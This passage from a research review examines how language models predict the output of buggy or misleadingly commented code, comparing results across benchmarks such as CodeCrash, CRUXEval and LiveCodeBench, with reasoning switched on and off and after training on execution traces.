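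For `sum_to_n`, prior expectations favoured the wrong answer. If larger models had stronger prior expectations and were otherwise unchanged, they would resist false hints better, but they would also more often mistake what a mutated program was meant to do for what it does. Kukreja and colleagues' false statement about Germany's capital likewise influenced larger models less.

### Reasoning-trained models and false hints

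On unaltered LiveCodeBench problems, the three reasoning-trained models scored almost perfectly. The table shows how many percentage points they lost under each kind of false message and how many tokens they used on average. Lam and colleagues ran o3-mini at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Normal accuracy | False comments | False prints | False hints | Tokens, unaltered | Tokens, false hints |
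|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | −12.3 | −3.5 | −19.6 | 240 | 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0% | −5.6 | −0.6 | −28.4 | 1,084 | 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | −2.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 906 | 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | −4.6 | −1.9 | −1.0 | 1,518 | 3,713 |

False hints hardly affected R1 or QwQ, but o3-mini lost a fifth of its answers at low reasoning effort and more than a quarter at high effort. The pattern was the same on CRUXEval, where o3-mini lost 10.9 points at low effort and 13.1 at high effort, while R1 lost 2.3 and QwQ lost 0.8. Effort made much less difference there, and each figure comes from a single run.

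Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort halved the accuracy it lost to false comments but increased the accuracy it lost to false hints. This may be because a generic claim, such as that a function always returns zero, is easy to dismiss after a little checking, whereas a model that keeps thinking about a plausible wrong answer may find a way to justify it. Researchers can't check this directly because OpenAI doesn't release o3-mini's full reasoning. Long reasoning alone can't explain the larger loss from hints, since R1 and QwQ also used more than twice as many tokens as usual and still answered correctly.

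Lam and colleagues stopped o3-mini's reasoning at 20,000 tokens, which could have exaggerated its losses because some high-effort runs reached that limit. But the average was 3,767 tokens, so at most 19% of runs could have reached it, too few to account for a loss of 28 points.

The difference in prompts is a more serious concern. Ordinary models with chain-of-thought prompting were told to execute the program step by step, while the reasoning-trained models were only asked to predict the output. On the problems with false hints, GPT-4o scored 94.8% with the step-by-step instruction, and o3-mini scored 71.6% at high effort without it. Some of that gap may come from the instruction.

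### Runaway reasoning in QwQ-32B

In four of the 479 LiveCodeBench problems with false hints, QwQ-32B reasoned for more than 32,000 tokens. Lam and colleagues examined one of these cases in detail. The function returns the smallest sum of any three numbers, taken in list order, whose middle number is the largest. No such group exists in `[6, 5, 4, 3, 4, 5]`, so the function returns −1, but the false hint gave the return value as 12.

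QwQ first traced the loops correctly, got −1, and checked the result by retracing the second loop before it mentioned the hint. It repeated the trace several more times and kept getting −1, but assumed from the mismatch that it had missed something. It then searched for three numbers that add up to 12 (the list contains 3, 4 and 5). After trying to explain why 12 should be right, it wrote that it was confused, then repeated the word "Hmm" more than 12,000 times until the run was cut off. The running total of words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "hmm" grew almost exactly with the square of the reasoning's length.

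Lam and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between QwQ's tendency to justify the hint and its tendency to keep its own trace. QwQ's score on these problems fell by only five answers, so the four runaway cases could account for nearly all of the loss. If so, QwQ almost never followed a false hint, and its main failure was occasionally not stopping its checks.

False comments produce a milder form of the same behaviour. As the researchers added more false comments to the CRUXEval functions, QwQ's average reasoning grew from 1,391 to 1,814 tokens, while that of Qwen2.5-72B with chain-of-thought prompting fell from 295 to 275. Qwen2.5-72B didn't examine the comments and sometimes reached a conclusion too early.

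### Telling models to ignore comments

If models follow comments because they assume the user wants them to, telling them to ignore comments should stop them. Lam and colleagues added this instruction to the prompt and measured the percentage of correct answers on LiveCodeBench for three models without reasoning training.

| Model | Unaltered | False comments | False comments, told to ignore | False hints | False hints, told to ignore |
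|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, at once | 67.8 | 39.7 | 41.8 | 47.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o, at once | 64.5 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, at once | 54.9 | 47.9 | 48.0 | 32.6 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, written steps | 92.1 | 70.1 | 82.0 | 90.0 | 94.6 |
| GPT-4o, written steps | 94.4 | 87.5 | 89.4 | 94.8 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, written steps | 90.4 | 85.4 | 86.0 | 82.7 | 84.3 |

Telling the models to ignore the comments made almost no difference when they answered immediately. When they wrote out steps, the instruction recovered about 12 of the 22 points that DeepSeek-V3 had lost to false comments, and at most 2 points for the other two models. Misunderstanding what the user wanted can therefore explain only a small part of the errors. When a model has to answer immediately, it seems unable to ignore the comments even when told to. o3-mini would have been the most informative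 model to test, since it had the largest losses from hints among the reasoning-trained models.

In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) found that models generally performed worse as names became less informative or more misleading, and that wrong outputs often matched the meaning a false name suggested. The researchers tried to reduce this pattern by changing the prompt and giving the models extra training, but it remained.

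### Four ways of renaming

CodeCrash replaced names with neutral ones but didn't make them false. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, compared four kinds of renaming:

- **Placeholders**, such as `class1` and `var2`.
- **Look-alikes**, long strings of characters that are hard to tell apart.
- **Terms from an unrelated field**, such as the medical `adrenaline_fd`.
- **Misleading names**, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up.

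They applied these to LiveCodeBench and to ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes (bundles of related functions) whose names are longer and more descriptive. To make the tracing difficult, they kept only programs with many possible paths through the code: 96 from LiveCodeBench and 37 from ClassEval. The models wrote out their steps. The figures are average percentages of correct answers over five runs.

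| Programs | Model | Original names | Placeholders | Look-alikes | Unrelated field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval | GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| ClassEval | Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| ClassEval | DeepSeek-V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| ClassEval | Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
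| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | DeepSeek-V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Nearly every kind of renaming lowered accuracy, which Le and colleagues take as evidence that models rely on names even when the task depends only on what the code does. But misleading names did much less harm than look-alike names, which differ by one character. Averaged across the four models, misleading names lowered accuracy by 3 points on LiveCodeBench and 4 on ClassEval, while look-alikes lowered it by 14 and 9. If models mainly got their answers from what names mean, a function called `compute_max` that actually adds should mislead them more than a meaningless string. The larger losses from look-alikes are easier to explain as slips in which the model confuses two similarly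 named variables.

Le and colleagues report accuracy but didn't count how many wrong answers fitted the misleading name, so even the 3 or 4 points may include slips. Each of the 37 ClassEval programs accounts for almost 3 points, so DeepSeek-V3's fall from 90.0% to 69.3% is about eight programs. The four models come from different companies and none has reasoning training, so the study can't show the effect of size or reasoning training.

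### A check for remembered outputs

Le and colleagues suspected that familiar names helped models recall outputs they had seen during training. To test this, they had GPT-4o write new inputs that changed the programs' correct outputs. They then counted how often a model gave the output for the old input, leaving out programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false. This is similar to counting reversions, except that the input changes instead of the code.

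With the original names on LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gave the old output on 13 samples and Llama 4 Maverick on 9. Both counts fell to 5 with look-alike names. With misleading names, they fell to 2 for GPT-4o and 3 for Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek-V3 never gave the old output on LiveCodeBench, and on ClassEval the effect almost disappeared for every model.

These counts are small, and the researchers had no measure of accidental matches like the one Yang and colleagues got by counting reversions in the other direction. Still, the decline after renaming helps show whether reversion depends on familiar names or familiar code, which Yang and colleagues' study left open. The models repeated old outputs less often when only the names changed and the logic stayed the same. Names evidently help trigger the memory, though the 5 remaining matches suggest that the code's structure can sometimes trigger it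 alone.

Structure can also reveal what a program is for. Le and colleagues separately asked models to summarise code and had GPT-4o grade the summaries. The score for GPT-4o's own summaries of whole ClassEval classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 without the original names. It recognised a Minesweeper game with those names, but described the code line by line without them. On LiveCodeBench, where variables often have one-letter names anyway, its score barely changed, from 73.4 to 70.1. A model can therefore infer the purpose of a standard algorithm from its structure alone, so the neutral names in CodeCrash don't prevent it from forming expectations about what the code does.

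### Following a hint and inferring intent

An answer of 3 for `minimumCost("0011")` isn't an intent-driven error in the same sense as an answer of 15 for `sum_to_n(5)`, because the false hint gives a result but no purpose for the function. A reader who worked out what `minimumCost` was meant to do would answer 2, which is also what it returns.

The results for o3-mini support treating the two errors separately. At high effort, it never reverted to the original behavior of Yang and colleagues' mutated list functions, but false hints lowered its LiveCodeBench score by 28 points. The comparison is imperfect because only Yang and colleagues told models to execute the program exactly as written. Even so, if o3-mini gave the intended result whenever something other than the code suggested it, it should have failed both tests.

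Deference is a more natural explanation for o3-mini's errors. In real code, a comment that gives a specific return value may come from someone who ran the program, so it is some evidence of what the program returns. A model that gets only half of such problems right on its own has some reason to trust the comment. At high effort, o3-mini got every unaltered LiveCodeBench problem right, so it had much less reason to. The comparison with print statements also supports deference. The false comments and print statements contained the same kinds of message, but o3-mini at low effort lost 12.3 points to the comments and 3.5 to the print statements. R1 and QwQ showed smaller gaps in the same direction. If the words alone had distracted these models, it should have mattered less whether they appeared in a comment or a print statement. It did matter less for the models without reasoning training,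 which lost about 13 points to each when they answered immediately.

A comment that describes a purpose is closer to the situation in buggy code. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) built 45 sets of short Python functions in which either the code is wrong or its comment or name is.

| Version | Purpose given in the comment | What the code counts | Literal answer | Answer that follows the comment |
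|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | even numbers | even numbers | 2 | 2 |
| Comment changed | odd numbers | even numbers | 2 | 1 |
| Code changed | even numbers | odd numbers | 1 | 2 |

The last row is an ordinary bug, and an answer of 2 there is an intent-driven error. The middle row is closer to CodeCrash, except that the false comment states a purpose for the code. Abdelsalam and colleagues sorted each answer by whether it fitted the code, the comment, both or neither. All four models they tested often followed the comment or name when it contradicted the code. Those models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered without writing out steps. The researchers kept only pairs that had caused a conflict in at least one of the models, so the error rates are higher than they would be on typical code.

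Two studies suggest that misleading names still affect stronger models. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found that misleading names led reasoning models to make more errors with high confidence. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 kept plausible but wrong names when it turned deliberately scrambled code back into readable code. Claude could have traced every line correctly and kept the names because it assumed that whoever supplied them had a reason, so this result doesn't show that it misunderstood the code.

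## Reasoning switched on and off, and training on execution traces

QwQ-32B reverted far less often than Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but it was also newer, so reasoning training may not explain the whole difference. Researchers can remove most differences of this kind by comparing a model with itself, either with reasoning switched on and off or before and after training on execution traces, which record what programs do as they run. Nearly all of these comparisons use correct programs, which limits what they can show about buggy ones.

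### From CRUXEval to longer programs

For several years, the standard tests of output prediction were CRUXEval and the execution task of LiveCodeBench, which uses solutions to programming contest problems. LiveCodeBench keeps adding new problems, so researchers can test a model on ones that appeared after its training data ended. Without writing out intermediate steps, GPT-4 got just under two-thirds of CRUXEval right and GPT-4o did about as well on the LiveCodeBench task. Reasoning-trained models later solved nearly all of both.

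*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, from October 2026, uses longer programs. It has 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, with four questions per case. In two of them, the model predicts the program's final output, once for an input that gives a short run and once for an input that gives a longer one. In the other two, it predicts the values of several variables at a checkpoint in the longer run, either inside a loop or just after it. One program reads a string of 0s and 1s and loops once for each character. It prints 9 for a string of five characters and 251502 for a string of 1,002. Halfway through the longer run, its running total is 63250.

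Three of the models ran at two settings. The table gives the percentage of answers that were right.

| Model | Reasoning | All questions | Short run | Long run | Inside the loop | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | high | 74.8 | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | minimal | 25.2 | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | 63.8 | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
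| DeepSeek V4 Pro | off | 8.6 | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | high | 39.4 | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | off | 6.3 | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Reasoning raised the overall scores by 33 to 55 percentage points. The models were prompted for only the output in a fixed format, so those with reasoning off had little room to write out steps. The gap is therefore between long reasoning and almost none, and some of it may come simply from writing values down. In the CodeCrash study, asking GPT-4o for its steps alone raised its LiveCodeBench score by 30 points.

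Models still made more mistakes on longer runs when reasoning was on. At the high setting, four models, including GLM-5.3, answered 1,372 matched pairs of questions about the same Python programs. Moving to the longer input turned 339 right answers wrong and only 26 wrong answers right. The longer inputs also led to larger numbers and different branches, so length may not be the only cause. On one large routine from the graph library NetworkX, GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning got 6 of 120 questions right, and every other setting got none.

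Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning did no worse on long runs than on short ones. Long runs should be harder to trace, so its few right answers probably came from outputs that are easy to guess. A strong model can also avoid tracing, for example by recognising the algorithm or finding a formula for the result. The benchmark counts such answers as correct.

### Real projects, with written steps at both settings

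The gap between settings was much smaller in a study that asked for written steps throughout. Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, took 500 functions from older benchmarks and popular Python projects and divided them equally into simpler and more complex ones. The prompt included a solved example and told the model to execute the program step by step. These are the percentages of outputs that each model predicted correctly on the 250 more complex functions:

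| Model | Reasoning on or high | Reasoning off or low |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.2 | 32.4 (off) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.4 | 35.6 (off) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.4 | 42.0 (low) |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.2 | 35.6 (low) |

On the simpler functions, no model in the table gained as much as 2 points. The written steps probably account for part of the difference from the October 2026 results, but Liu and colleagues did not test this by running the lower settings without the step-by-step instruction. Two of the lower settings also allowed some reasoning.

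More reasoning helps less when a model lacks a fact about a library than when it has to keep count through a loop. Functions from real projects call other functions and libraries and pass around complicated objects, so a model can trace every visible line correctly and still get the result wrong. In one case, a model chose the right branch and value but returned the number 0 instead of the string "0".

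In 129 cases the lower setting was right and the higher one was wrong. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models overthought these problems. Those cases are under 3% of the roughly 5,000 pairs of answers compared (five models, 500 functions and two tasks), and ordinary variation between runs could produce that many.

### Correct steps as well as correct answers

*L0-Reasoning Bench* (Sun, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) graded the whole trace, because a correct output does not prove that the steps leading to it were correct. For every step, the model had to give the line number and any variable that changed, with its new value. A single mistake made the trace wrong. The prompt showed four correct traces of the same program on other inputs before the test input.

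A set of grammar rules generated the programs at random, using only simple operations such as adding two numbers or removing the last item of a list. They have no purpose that a model could guess, so the benchmark measures tracing almost on its own. The runs fall into four groups averaging 13, 80, 164 and 246 steps. OpenAI's o1 got 92.0% of traces entirely right and DeepSeek-R1 got 91.5%. Three other models ran with their reasoning on and off:

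| Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.1% | 86.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.6% | 23.3% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 80.4% | 45.3% |

Here the answer is a list of steps, so even a model with reasoning off writes down every value. Claude's 9-point gain with reasoning must therefore come from something beyond writing out the steps, such as planning or checking the trace. If errors were independent and every run had the average length of 126 steps, Claude's scores would mean one mistake in about 840 steps without reasoning and one in about 2,500 with it.

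The larger gaps for QwQ and the distilled model are less trustworthy. Sun and colleagues switched off reasoning in these models by starting the answer for them, which skips the reasoning they were trained to do first. QwQ then scored much lower than Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size, which scored 50.4%. A fair estimate of QwQ's gain from reasoning training is therefore closer to 36 points than to 63.

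Larger models also scored higher. The ordinary Qwen2.5 models rose from 11.3% at 7 billion parameters to 55.2% at 72 billion, and Llama 3.1 rose from 6.5% at 8 billion to 63.0% at 405 billion. The R1-distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters scored 56.8%, slightly more than the ordinary Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion. Because the programs have no purpose, all of these gains come from fewer slips.

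Strict grading can also penalise a model that interprets the program correctly. o3-mini scored 60.6%, below GPT-4o's 76.4%. Both often left out the last check of a loop's condition, although the four examples included it. This omission makes the trace wrong but doesn't necessarily change the output.

### Models tracing their own code

In *ReMind*, Gao, Peng and Ren (2025) tested whether a model can trace a program that it wrote. They gave five models or settings the same coding problems and kept only the problems that all five solved. This left 152 problems from HumanEval, an older set of short exercises, and 328 from LiveCodeBench. Each model then predicted the outputs of its own solutions and of the others'. It got credit for a program only if it was right on every test input. Each program had about 7 test inputs for HumanEval and 15 for LiveCodeBench. The columns for other models' code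 are averages over the four other sources, and all figures are rounded percentages.

| Model | HumanEval, own code | HumanEval, others' code | LiveCodeBench, own code | LiveCodeBench, others' code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 55 | 52 | 42 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86 | 53 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92 | 82 | 57 | 53 |
| o1, low effort | 96 | 84 | 62 | 54 |
| o1, high effort | 97 | 83 | 64 | 58 |

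Every model did best on its own code. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward familiar coding styles, which they tested by having each model rewrite the other models' programs before tracing them. Rewriting usually helped, raising R1's score on GPT-4o-mini's HumanEval solutions from 67% to 79%, for example. V3's score on the same solutions rose from 54% to 62%, still far below the 86% it scored on its own code, so style seems to be only part of the reason.

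DeepSeek made R1 by adding reasoning training to the base model behind V3, so these two rows come close to a before-and-after comparison. On other models' code, R1 scored higher than V3 by about 30 points on HumanEval and 13 on LiveCodeBench. Raising o1's reasoning effort from low to high made much less difference.

The LiveCodeBench scores are lower than the models' accuracy on individual inputs, because one wrong output fails the whole program. If errors were independent, a model that got 97% of inputs right would pass only about 63% of programs with 15 inputs each.

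### The blind spot of correct programs

These benchmarks can count an answer as a correct trace even if the model ignored the code, as one of V3's mistakes in that study illustrates. The function `minSubArraySum` finds the smallest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. For `[100, -33, 32, -1, 0, -2]`, it returns −33. V3 went through the loop number by number but wrongly treated −4 as smaller than −33, and answered −4. If it had used only the function's name and the list to find the smallest sum, it would have answered −33 and been marked correct.

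In a correct program, the intended and actual results are the same. An answer based on the program's purpose is therefore right, and an intent-driven error can't occur. Suppose a model treats a correct program in the same way as a faulty version of it. In the notation used for `sum_to_n`, its accuracy on the correct version is then

$$p_{\text{correct}} + p_{\text{intent}} = 1 - p_{\text{slip}}$$

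where the three probabilities are those for the faulty version. The invented Models A, B and C would score 55%, 90% and 95% on such a benchmark. B would look far better than A, although it gives the intended result for buggy code more often.

DeepSeek-Coder-33B fits this formula closely. On mutated list functions, its correct answers and reversions add up to 91.3%, and it got 91.7% of the unmutated versions right. Judged only by its accuracy on the unmutated versions, the model would seem to trace such code reliably.

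The rise from 25.2% to 74.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore good evidence that reasoning removes slips, but it doesn't show whether intent-driven errors became rarer or more common. Examining the wrong answers wouldn't help either. Liu and colleagues sorted failures into 18 kinds, such as losing track of a loop's iterations, but a model that relied on a function's purpose would usually have answered correctly, leaving no failure to classify.

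Some of these tests make it harder for a model to guess the answer from a program's purpose. L0-Bench programs have no purpose, and CRUXEval functions are all called `f`, which hides the purpose unless the code itself reveals it. The checkpoint questions of October 2026 also make guessing harder, because a model can rarely work out what a contest program's variables hold halfway through just from knowing what the program is for. At high reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5 points lower on values inside the loop than on the final output of the same long runs. Some of that difference could come from final outputs that the model worked out without tracing, but the checkpoint questions are also harder because they require several values at once.

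### Training on records of execution

Models normally learn about code from its text, which rarely shows what happens when the code runs. *CWM* (2025), by Meta's FAIR CodeGen team, describes the Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model trained partly on execution traces. The team ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the local variables before and after each line. During training, the model gets the code and has to predict the recorded values. For `sum_to_n(5)`, it would have to write every value of `total`, ending at 10.

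Training on execution traces ought to discourage intent-driven errors, since a trace records what the program did rather than what the programmer wanted. This only works if the training data includes faulty programs, as Meta's does. The team had a Llama model write solutions to contest problems and kept a balance of correct and incorrect ones to trace. Other training data came from records of coding agents, and in 45% of those records the agent had to repair a bug that the team had planted by, for instance, replacing an operator or swapping two variables.

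In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, cited in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, adding execution traces to the training raised the output prediction score on CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix reported problems in real projects. After further training, the model scored 18.6% on it without traces and 18.4% with them, so better tracing evidently doesn't lead to better repairs by itself.

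After reinforcement learning, the full 32-billion-parameter model scored 94.3% on CRUXEval. On the real-project functions that Liu and colleagues used, it correctly predicted 51.8% of outputs, fewer than any of the four general models with reasoning on. CRUXEval tests correct functions with uninformative names, so the score can't show whether the faulty programs in the training data made the model less likely to give the expected answer instead of the code's actual output.

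### Models that simulate their own faulty solutions

Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, came closer to testing this, because their models had to predict the output of code that was sometimes wrong. In the first of two training stages, the models learned from step-by-step explanations in ordinary English, which a Qwen model had written from recorded traces. The researchers warned the Qwen model that "the code could have bugs making it NOT do what the names suggest" and told it to follow the trace without proposing fixes. They discarded any explanation that ended in the wrong output.

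One published sample seems to contain a bug of this sort. A function called `translate` converts a number from one range to another, but it subtracts the lower end of the new range, apparently instead of the lower end of the old one. Both lower ends are 0 in the sample, so the mistake doesn't affect the result. As with `sum_to_n(0)`, the model can't learn from this example whether to follow the code or its purpose when the two disagree.

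The explanations raised CRUXEval scores more than extra size did. With them, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 37.5% to 68.0%, and the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 48.5% to 75.5%.

The second stage was reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for each correctly predicted output. Maimon and colleagues kept only correct solutions to contest problems for this stage. Because these programs worked as intended, a model that inferred the output from a program's purpose would have earned the same reward as one that traced the code. This stage also raised accuracy on contest programs more than the first did. On solutions to LiveCodeBench problems, CWM's base model predicted 30.3% of outputs correctly after the first stage alone and 89.6% after both.

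The tests included faulty programs, because the researchers kept all 20 solutions that each model wrote per problem, right or wrong. The simulation prompt contained only the code and the input, without the task description or the expected output. After training both to solve problems and to predict outputs, CWM correctly predicted the outputs of its own solutions 80.2% of the time on problems from CodeContests, another contest collection, and 86.5% on LiveCodeBench. The released version scored 57.7% and 68.6%.

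These scores are weaker evidence of literal tracing than they look, because most of the solutions were correct. A similar version of CWM passed the sample tests with about 73% of its CodeContests solutions and 82% of its LiveCodeBench solutions. A model that always predicted the expected output would therefore have scored at least roughly that much without detecting any bugs.

Better evidence comes from using the predictions to choose between solutions. The researchers had a model write several solutions, simulate each on the sample tests, and submit the one it predicted would pass the most. If the model had predicted that every solution would pass, this method would have been no better than choosing at random. Instead, it improved the results by several percentage points and worked nearly as well as choosing by running the code. The models must therefore have predicted that many faulty programs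 would produce wrong outputs.

In one published run, a model correctly predicted the output of its own buggy program. The task was to decide whether typing a string, with some keystrokes replaced by Backspace, can produce a second string. Pressing Backspace on an empty line should do nothing, but the model's first program left out this case. The correct answers for four test cases were yes, no, no, yes. Asked to simulate its program, the model predicted no for all four, which is what the program prints. It then compared its prediction with the expected answers, found the missing case and fixed the program.

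Ordinary reasoning training was not enough to make this procedure work. When Qwen3-32B, a reasoning-trained model without the extra training, tried to improve its LiveCodeBench solutions by simulating them, its success rate fell from 58.6% to 38.5%. Maimon and colleagues read some of the attempts made without the extra training and found unused feedback and trouble predicting the outputs.

Maimon and colleagues contrast their results with those of Gu and colleagues, whose models often gave a correct solution's output for a faulty program. The two studies are hard to compare because Gu and colleagues used only faulty programs that had passed weak checks, while Maimon and colleagues used whatever their models produced. More importantly, Maimon and colleagues did not count how many wrong predictions matched the expected output. They could have, since they knew the expected output of every test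 and the actual output of every solution.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

More reasoning does not always help. o3-mini lost more accuracy to false hints at high reasoning effort than at low, and *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* describes tasks on which several models got worse as they reasoned longer. None of those tasks involves predicting a program's output, but two are relevant to how a model might go wrong with buggy code.

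The task that contains code is called Misleading Python. The model reads that someone has, for example, an apple and an orange, then sees one to five irrelevant pieces of Python, and has to say how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with reasoning off, but its accuracy fell to about 80% when the researchers asked for long reasoning. With the same kind of increase in reasoning, o3 improved and DeepSeek-R1 stayed about level. In the reasoning they could read, the researchers saw models try to use everything in the prompt, including the distractions.

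This is almost the reverse of an intent-driven error, since the model gives too much weight to irrelevant code. The same tendency could help with output prediction, where every line may matter, but it could do harm if it led a model to give weight to a misleading comment.

The other task is closer to reversion, although it contains no code. The researchers wrote trivial questions that resemble famous puzzles. In one, there is a 50.7% chance that two people in a room of n share a birthday, and the question is how many rooms there are. Claude Opus 4 and R1 did worse on these questions when they reasoned for longer. Their responses often included a comparison to the birthday paradox and then applied the method for solving it. Adding unrelated distractions tended to raise accuracy, most of all for o3, apparently because the distractions made the puzzle harder to recognise.

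In the reversion tests on mutated programs, reasoning-trained models reverted least. The changed puzzles suggest the opposite, since a model that treats a changed puzzle as the original might do the same with a mutated `slice`, and longer reasoning would give it more time to recall the familiar version. One likely reason for the difference is that a model tracing code has something definite to do at each step, whereas a model asked about the number of rooms can only work through the puzzle it remembers. The prompts in the reversion tests also instructed models to execute the code exactly as written. On Redefine, where the prompt likewise states which rule to follow, Claude Sonnet 4 improved with longer reasoning, and o3 and o4-mini stayed about the same.

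## What the models' reasoning and internal activity show

When a model answers 15 for `sum_to_n(5)`, its score doesn't show whether it inferred the answer from the function's name or got the behavior of `range` wrong. The steps it writes before answering and measurements of its internal activity may each show which.

### Errors in reasoning-trained models' traces

*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) examines the failed traces of four reasoning-trained models: DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The study used 427 Python programs, all reference solutions from the HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench benchmarks, with twelve inputs each: five ordinary inputs, five edge cases such as empty strings or very large numbers, and two invalid inputs, such as text where the program needs a number. The models had to explain their reasoning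 and predict the output, or recognise that an invalid input would cause an error.

Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the benchmark and the kind of input. The models failed on about 6% of ordinary inputs and 11% of edge cases. Three researchers labelled where and why each failed trace first departed from the real execution, and three others reviewed the labels. The table gives each category's share of the roughly 1,400 failures on valid inputs. The last column is this report's judgement, based on the descriptions, because the researchers did not sort errors by intent.

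| Category | Share | Published example | Likely kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 48% | working out 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9 | slip |
| Indexing | 9% | reading an empty loop as one that runs | either |
| Misreported output | 8% | building "aaayyyaba", then reporting "aaayyyaab" | slip |
| Skipped statements | 8% | leaving out updates inside a loop | either |
| Unchecked logic | 7% | taking 2639 for a prime number | either |
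| Misread input | 7% | getting the length of a string wrong | slip |
| Control flow | 6% | judging a false comparison to be true | either |
| Built-in functions | 4% | giving the wrong result for a hash function | either |
| Hallucination | 2% | making up large numbers instead of computing them | slip |

About two-thirds of the failures look like slips. In the remaining third, the model could have wrongly assumed that the code does something sensible, for instance by taking the branch the author presumably wanted. Careless errors could be labeled the same way, so a third is closer to an upper bound than an estimate. The true share is probably much lower, because guessing a correct program's output from its purpose usually gives the right answer.

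One of Claude's errors shows how hard the two are to separate. In a function that finds a number's largest prime factor, one input produced the loop `for i in range(-11, 0, -1)`. Claude took it to run through −11, −10 and so on up to −1. Traced literally, it does nothing:

1. The first candidate value is −11.
2. The step is −1, so Python counts down and continues only while the value is above the stop value, 0.
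3. Since −11 is already below 0, the loop produces no values and its body never runs.

Programmers write loops to do something, and the similar `range(11, 0, -1)` runs eleven times, so Claude may have supplied the values that would make the loop useful. The trace is also consistent with Claude having confused the direction of counting, which is how the researchers classify the error.

Another of Claude's errors on the same function is clearly a slip. For 13195, it stopped at the factor 2639 without checking whether that number is prime (2639 = 7 × 13 × 29). The right answer is 29, which a model would also have reached by ignoring the code and finding the largest prime factor.

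The researchers also tried to repair 439 computation errors. They ran each miscalculated expression in Python, then gave the model the correct value along with the correct part of its trace. This fixed 258 of the 439 answers, which suggests that the arithmetic was the problem in most cases. In the others, the model sometimes failed to use the corrected value or made another mistake.

The nine categories leave out the 292 failures on invalid inputs. Those failures may be more relevant to buggy code, because they resemble the missed crashes in Spiess and colleagues' tests.

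### Right answers from flawed reasoning

A model can also reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) had human experts judge the explanations behind correct predictions on LiveCodeBench. They tested six models, which had at most 8 billion parameters and no reasoning training.

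| Model | Correct predictions | Share of those with flawed reasoning | Correct with sound reasoning, out of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62% | 13% | 54% |
| SemCoder | 48% | 16% | 40% |
| Llama 3.2 | 41% | 61% | 16% |
| CodeGemma | 39% | about 50% | about 19% |
| GraniteCode | 34% | 42% | 20% |
| Mistral | 32% | 50% | 16% |

Llama 3.2 predicted more outputs correctly than GraniteCode but gave fewer correct answers backed by sound reasoning. SemCoder had a low share of flawed reasoning, possibly because it was trained to describe a program's execution in words.

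Some of the correct answers with flawed reasoning were lucky guesses. The function `isAcronym` checks whether a string consists of the first letters of a list of words. For the words "an" and "apple" and the string "a", it compares "a" with "aa" and returns `False`. Mistral also answered `False`, but it reasoned that "apple" does not begin with "a". With only two possible answers, a model that guesses at random is right half the time.

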